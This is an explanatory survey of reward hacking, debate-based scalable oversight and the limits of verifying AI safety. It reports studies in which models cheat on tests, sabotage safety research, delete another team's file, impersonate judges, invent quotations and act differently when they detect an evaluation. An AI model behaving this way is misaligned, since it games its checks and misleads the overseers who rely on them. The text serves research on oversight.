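Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimization by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

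- d(α − βd) for the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy model's size and data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues fitted it on values of n up to 1,000 and found that it predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked only like stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

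Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxies would have slowed the gold score's rise without reversing it, so the errors can't have been both independent and normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that they depend on true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that covers the amount of both optimization and preference data. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

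Much of the recent evidence comes from coding tasks, where the proxy is usually a set of automated tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined OpenAI's o3 by inspecting suspiciously high scores and having another model check its outputs. Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 reward hacked in 80% of runs normally, 70% when asked not to, and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer intended (METR's figures, reproduced in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

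Such habits can spread beyond the tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to hack the company's own coding environments. The models then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. According to Rogero, the misbehavior included deception and sabotage of safety research. He reports that further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger version with 80 hackable environments. The resulting model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations but behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

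The rate of reward hacking in 2026 varies widely between models. A tracker from the safety company Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. Preserving files in use was an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense.

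A low rate of reward hacking on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models new coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, first in the project's history and then across the file system. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models. According to Rogero's summary of the results, models that don't hack the standard tasks may start hacking again on harder variants.

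The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analyzed sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate of cheating showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI infers that the details of training matter as well as capability. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher. When asked afterward, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

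### Choosing a safeguard

The hackability theorem is a reason not to treat a learned reward as a specification. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The validation needs evidence other than the score that training optimized. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, anyone watching only the proxy score would have kept optimizing long after the gold score peaked.

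Beyond that, the right safeguard depends on the expected error. If the proxy omits something that could get much worse, designers should protect it or keep revising the proxy. If the policy has moved away from the reward model's data, they should collect comparisons of its current answers, since more comparisons of the old ones may not help. For coding agents, the proxy is often the easiest part to fix. Rogero reports broad agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking, although more capable models find more ways around them. Training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is riskier, because the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

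Quantilization suits tasks that the base policy already does fairly well and rarely gets disastrously wrong. It is much less useful for gaining new abilities. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the guarantee then allows harm to become a million times more likely than under the base model.

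## What debate can and cannot settle

Most safeguards against reward hacking rely on someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When nobody can do that unaided, developers can use debate, a form of scalable oversight that checks a system's answers but not the system itself. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

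*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code and the other looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

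### Perfect debaters and a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE includes many problems the judge could not solve alone.

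Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with 30 options at each move. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, far too many to analyze. But the debater who answers "yes" can play the first player's moves, and the other can play the second player's. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when "yes" is correct, so the judge only has to recognize a winning position at the end.

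Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general pattern like this, where v is the judge's verdict on answer y to question x:

∃c₁ ∀c₂ … ∃c₂ₙ₋₁ ∀c₂ₙ v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true

The answer is correct exactly when there is an opening argument c₁ for it such that, for every reply c₂, there is a further argument, and so on until the judge accepts.

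The proof assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner and colleagues doubt that the second assumption is even a useful approximation. They argue that an AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of such problems, and that its advantage over people will more likely come from what it has learned about the world. The theorem therefore describes what debate could settle in principle, and later theoretical work examines how much of this still holds when the debaters' computing power is also limited.

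### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran in 2020 with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so the opponent can question the copy later. None of the rule changes stopped one trick, the obfuscated argument.

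A dishonest debater can win even when the honest one knows the claim is false, as in a debate over whether a large number is prime. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing any of its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but saying which one would require information about the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor a suitably chosen number. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one divides it again. The judge almost always ends up checking a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

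Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. They were more worried by physics questions. For every one they were studying, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that looked just like an honest one. To do this, a debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about even odds of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for the subclaim, treat it as established, and repeat. After twenty rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has about ten false premises to build on, but doesn't know which ones they are.

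Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments about physics each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement. If 30 independent statements are each 99% certain, the chance that they are all true is only 74%.

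Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can trust only the conclusions that this much computing power can verify. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, where a randomized, polynomial-time check of a written proof is enough. They thought debate could still handle arguments short enough to search for a flaw and arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong.

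### Protocols for limited debaters

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computation, and the judge needs to check only one step. But the coder in the earlier example would have to document every piece of the program in enough detail to answer any possible criticism. If an argument has d levels and each claim splits into q subclaims, the debaters' work grows as q^d.

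In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps the option of examining only part of an argument. Three new coauthors later found an error in the main theorem and corrected it. In the July 2026 version, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
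4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last one.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to the error in Bob's probability estimate, but only if she correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error falls to about 1 point. She then earns almost nothing, whereas she would probably have won in the original form of debate.

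Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim by doubting each of its subclaims a little. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that safety doesn't depend on this condition, because Bob can still win on average against false claims whose arguments are unstable. Obfuscation then mainly makes debate less useful, because the protocol rejects some correct arguments that it can't distinguish from false ones.

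The guarantee has limits even for stable arguments. It holds on average over questions, so Alice may still answer a small share wrongly. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/256, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1, so training would have to detect a very small advantage.

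### How delicate an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

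Suppose an AI system has written a research paper, and one of its assumptions is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she called supportive, and the chance that he picks a misreported one is at least

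(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single misreported paper would reverse the majority, so Bob can't be sure the claim is true unless he checks all 50.

The general measure of delicacy is fractional block sensitivity, which is the ρ in ρ-stability. To calculate it, Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ. Using weights that achieve this minimum, Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

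Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues compare ρ^d, which sets the number of debates needed, with the q^d judgments needed to check everything. For three levels with 99 subclaims at each step, the figures are:

| What Alice says at each step | Lies needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ | ρ³ | q³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
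| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first row, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 300 debates catch it 99% of the time. In the last row, debate saves nothing. An ordinary mathematical proof belongs in the last row, because one wrong step can ruin it. A computer can check such a proof, but it can't check a long chain of human judgments.

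Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol has a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each question and not just to the average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But the protocol covers the same class of problems. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim and find a way of arguing that isn't too delicate.

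### Human judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgments. For ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that means at least 52.

The proof uses two judges. For any checker that asks the first judge m questions, there is a set of final judgments such that reversing them would overturn the conclusion, yet the checker asks about any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. The second judge gives the opposite answer to exactly those questions and agrees with the first on everything else. This reverses the correct conclusion, but the checker won't notice unless it asks one of the questions on which the judges differ. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker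 can see the whole argument, but it requires the final questions to be different from one another.

The bound also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the checker can ask people questions and read their answers but knows nothing about how they arrive at them. All earlier theory of debate made the same assumption, and Li and colleagues conclude that extending debate to more delicate arguments will require relaxing it.

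There is a precedent in complexity theory, where a verifier that can use the internal structure of a computation can check far more than one that sees only its outputs. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this method will carry over to human judgment, since someone would have to "read the code" of that judgment. They also describe a 2026 result by Chen, Kalai and Xi, which shows that a single AI system can prove its answers to a weak verifier, without an opponent, if the judgments follow a suitable algebraic formula. Nobody has shown that human judgments follow one. A weaker regularity might be enough, such as people answering similar questions in similar ways, but researchers would have to study people to establish it.

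### When the judge is wrong

These protocols all treat the judge's final answer as correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where no one knows which. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

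It is hard to decide which questions should count when measuring human accuracy. People might answer 99.9% of everyday questions correctly, but trained debaters could repeatedly steer debates toward strange questions from the remaining 0.1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research: optimization would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

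The researcher Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. He also suggested raising ε until debate stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, though he conceded that this "isn't amazing".

Judging errors can also multiply during training. In Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters learn the judge's standards from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. On some problems, the best learner makes only d mistakes when every verdict is right, but on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, it makes about 10,000 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, 1,000 wrong labels would lead to about 1,000 mistakes plus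 smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that debaters can't learn if each tries to win, but can learn with a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate.

Allowing for error is easier if someone can measure it. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on two rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check accepts a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

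### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the judges in that study agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

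Another 2024 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, used weak AI models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. Debate had a smaller advantage in this experiment, which suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from showing judges evidence they didn't have, and less of it from helping them reason about that evidence.

A model that lies half the time is also an unusually bad adviser. Recchia and colleagues instead told 192 participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model itself was right 75% of the time. Showing participants its arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

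*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known technology, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. The AI judges in the table had no such belief built in.

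| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped people, but individuals still chose the wrong one of two statements more than 40% of the time.

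Debaters in that experiment had no training in exploiting a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary debates. It is more relevant to training debaters, which would also favor whatever sways the judge.

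Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges that were all copies of one small model. By the standard formula for correlated votes, seven such judges provide barely more information than one. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one.

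Debate can also fail because the critic has nothing to add. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution before a weaker model judged it. They compared this with consultancy in which the solver could choose its own answer. On a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, debate improved judging by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results.

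### Training with debate

A good judge is only one part of a case for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims such a case would need: that the system has become good at debate, that doing well at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest once people use it, and that its uses can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim, while the first depends on training.

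Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model was rewarded for convincing the judge on its own, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

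They then trained the same model to act as both solver and critic, and rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The steady accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers can't tell when accuracy peaks on tasks without known answers.

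The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. In a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training made the solver more accurate, but the critic still learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

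### Wider gaps in ability

The judge and the debaters in these experiments are fairly close in ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and overseen. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. They tested four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a task about hidden backdoors in code, and war games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

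A good result for one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about a pair that is further apart. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing each pair before relying on it, by measuring whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Their test needs problems with known answers, so for questions nobody can check, developers would have to assume that the critic and the judge behave as they did in the test.

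## Limits on verifying that a system is safe

Debate lets a judge assess one answer at a time, whereas verification has to cover every input in advance. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can't check all programs this way, even when the only rule is never to open the safe. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends this limit to almost every rule about a program's behavior.

### Rice's theorem

Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a password" is such a property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

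Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the standard proof. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program has some property P. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P, and choose a program q that has it. To find out whether a machine M ever stops on an input w, write a new program that does two things with any input y:

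1. Run M on w.
2. If that run ends, output whatever q would output for y.

If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like q, so it has P. If M never stops, the new program never gets past step 1, so it behaves like the endless loop and lacks P. We could therefore use the checker to tell whether M stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M and w. If the endless loop has P, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

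The gatekeeper can at least catch every program that opens the safe. But suppose the rule is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every violation of this rule, or every case of compliance. If the report for one secret stops growing while the other continues, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished the shorter report or is only slow.

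### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. Their test program runs an arbitrary machine, which harms nobody, and then a routine called HarmHumans, so the program is harmful exactly when the machine stops. A correct Harm function therefore can't exist, just as Rice's checker can't.

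"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person. It defines containment as requiring a controller that blocks every harmful program and allows every other one. A controller that blocked every harmful program and some harmless ones would fail this definition but still protect people.

The proof also has to show that a result about arbitrary programs applies to a particular AI. For this step, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, but a laptop with enough memory can do that too. The proof requires a system that makes harm depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, and whether an AI does so depends on how people build and use it. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes that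 the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

Engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must use a general programming language and take in the state of the world. That is a claim about how useful a restricted system could be, which computability theory doesn't settle.

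### Systems built to be checked

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but reject the pessimistic conclusion. In their view, because developers choose what to build, they don't have to certify an arbitrary AI. They can start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which gives an unlimited number of systems with proofs of safety.

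Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt. A neural network that takes L bits of input always finishes after a fixed amount of computation, so in principle someone could try all 2^L inputs. That is about a million inputs for 20 bits, but more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300 bits.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a less demanding method. A judge function checks each output and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails. For example, a network that estimates probabilities might output 1.3. Forcing every output into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability without any analysis of the network. The same method would guarantee harmless advice if someone could write a function that recognizes it, but they assume such a function exists and concentrate on the rest of the problem.

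Even if a language model halts after each reply, an agent that calls it repeatedly may run forever. The filter also judges each reply separately, so it can miss a series of acceptable replies that together have an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps or forcing the agent to end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, that specialists have examined.

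Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could read a number n, run a machine M for n steps, and take an unsafe action only if M stops within those steps. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when M never stops, so no algorithm can decide safety for all programs of this kind. Certifying safety in principle therefore requires a limit on input size as well as running time. Real computers have both limits because their memory is finite.

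Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one system at a time. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can decide which safety properties hold across all finite hardware configurations. This matters for an AI that might move itself to hardware of any size. A developer certifying one model on one kind of machine doesn't need such a general guarantee, but even that certification may take impractically long.

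### Why finite networks are hard to check

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which units had positive outputs, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and checking it would be routine. But n units can have up to 2^n combinations of positive and zero outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

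They then verified 45 real networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, so it can ignore many units. They proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialized tools had handled only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

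Chatbots use transformers, a different kind of network. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers that read a text of any length and accept or reject it. A procedure can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, but under standard assumptions the time required grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size in the worst case. A small transformer can count to 2^(2^N), which is about 18 billion billion for N = 6, so the shortest text it accepts may be about that long.

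Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that deployed language models have limited numerical precision and a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in. Undecidability therefore doesn't strictly apply to them, and the relevant obstacle is NP-hardness. The number of possible prompts is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of length 100.

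### What passing tests establishes

Developers mostly rely on testing a sample of cases. If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes 10,000 tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.0003. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion requires about 3 billion tests.

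The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. People trying to make a system misbehave send different inputs. The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 basic requests, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6%.

Agarwal combines the limits of testing and of computation in a trilemma. A checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. No checker can be all three, but any two are possible:

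| Property given up | What a developer can still get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact answers for limited networks, perhaps after a very long wait | Reluplex |
| Completeness | Fast proofs that cover only some of the inputs | Tracking the range of values through each layer |
| Soundness | Fast estimates that may be wrong | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke misbehavior |

Agarwal uses a simple classifier to illustrate the limit of testing. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and it counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart. A tester who refuses to certify anything unsafe must then reject both, even though the one with the 0.04 threshold is safe. More tests narrow the gaps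 between tested numbers but can't eliminate them.

Agarwal presents this as a limit on every tractable checker, but the proof assumes a checker that learns only from the outputs it sees. Anyone who can read θ knows the answer at once. A checker that reads the network's weights can do better, as Agarwal's experiment shows. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that tracks ranges of values proved this for every point in a smaller square covering 49% of the region. That square contains infinitely many points, so no finite set of tests could have proved the same. The method failed for squares covering 64% or more of the region. The network had reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of points, so the property may not be true everywhere. Checking a network from its weights is still NP-hard in the worst case.

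### Telling the truth until it has power

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no research can establish that a language model is safe. A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity on January 1, 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules fit everything a researcher could observe before that date. The date has passed without such a takeover, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

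Arvan adds that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test results, and that no safety test has given a model real power over humanity. He concludes that progress in testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) is an illusion, and that only policing, military force and social incentives could keep AI in line, as they do with people.

The argument is correct as a claim about proof, but it is also very general. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if someone examines them before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Philosophers still disagree about why we should expect the next one to be green, but few conclude that we have no idea what color it will be. Arvan's remedy also depends on induction, because a model that responds to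 incentives today may have learned to respond to them only until it has power.

The number of rules that fit the data doesn't determine how probable each one is. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that honesty is 99 times as likely as delayed lying. If both rules predict that the model will pass every test, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million tests. The tests can't help the observer choose between these two rules, but they don't make delayed lying more likely either.

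The comparison with emeralds understates the risk because an AI system with hidden goals, unlike an emerald, could have a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them. How likely this is depends on how training shapes goals, which is an empirical question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, meaning tests the system would probably fail if the claim were false. An ordinary quiz about honesty is not a severe test for delayed lying. A fake opportunity to seize power is a better test if the system believes the opportunity is real.

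### When a system can recognize the setting

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more precise version of the problem. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions.
- The system can respond to cues that suggest a test, as some current models do.
- Two possible systems behave identically in the observed interactions and differently elsewhere.

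The two systems then produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional. To show that such systems exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation, and its behavior changed when the prompt only implied one.

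A second result is more helpful to evaluators. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any kind of response in tests and in real use, and let I be the information the system has about which setting it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the two settings are equally common and the system's only clue identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time. I is then about 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, so V is at most 0.1. A system that can hardly tell tests from real use can't behave very differently in the two settings, so evaluators can get more informative results by making tests more realistic. But a difference of 10 percentage points is still far too large if the response is catastrophic, and evaluators can't safely give a system real control of critical infrastructure to see what it does.

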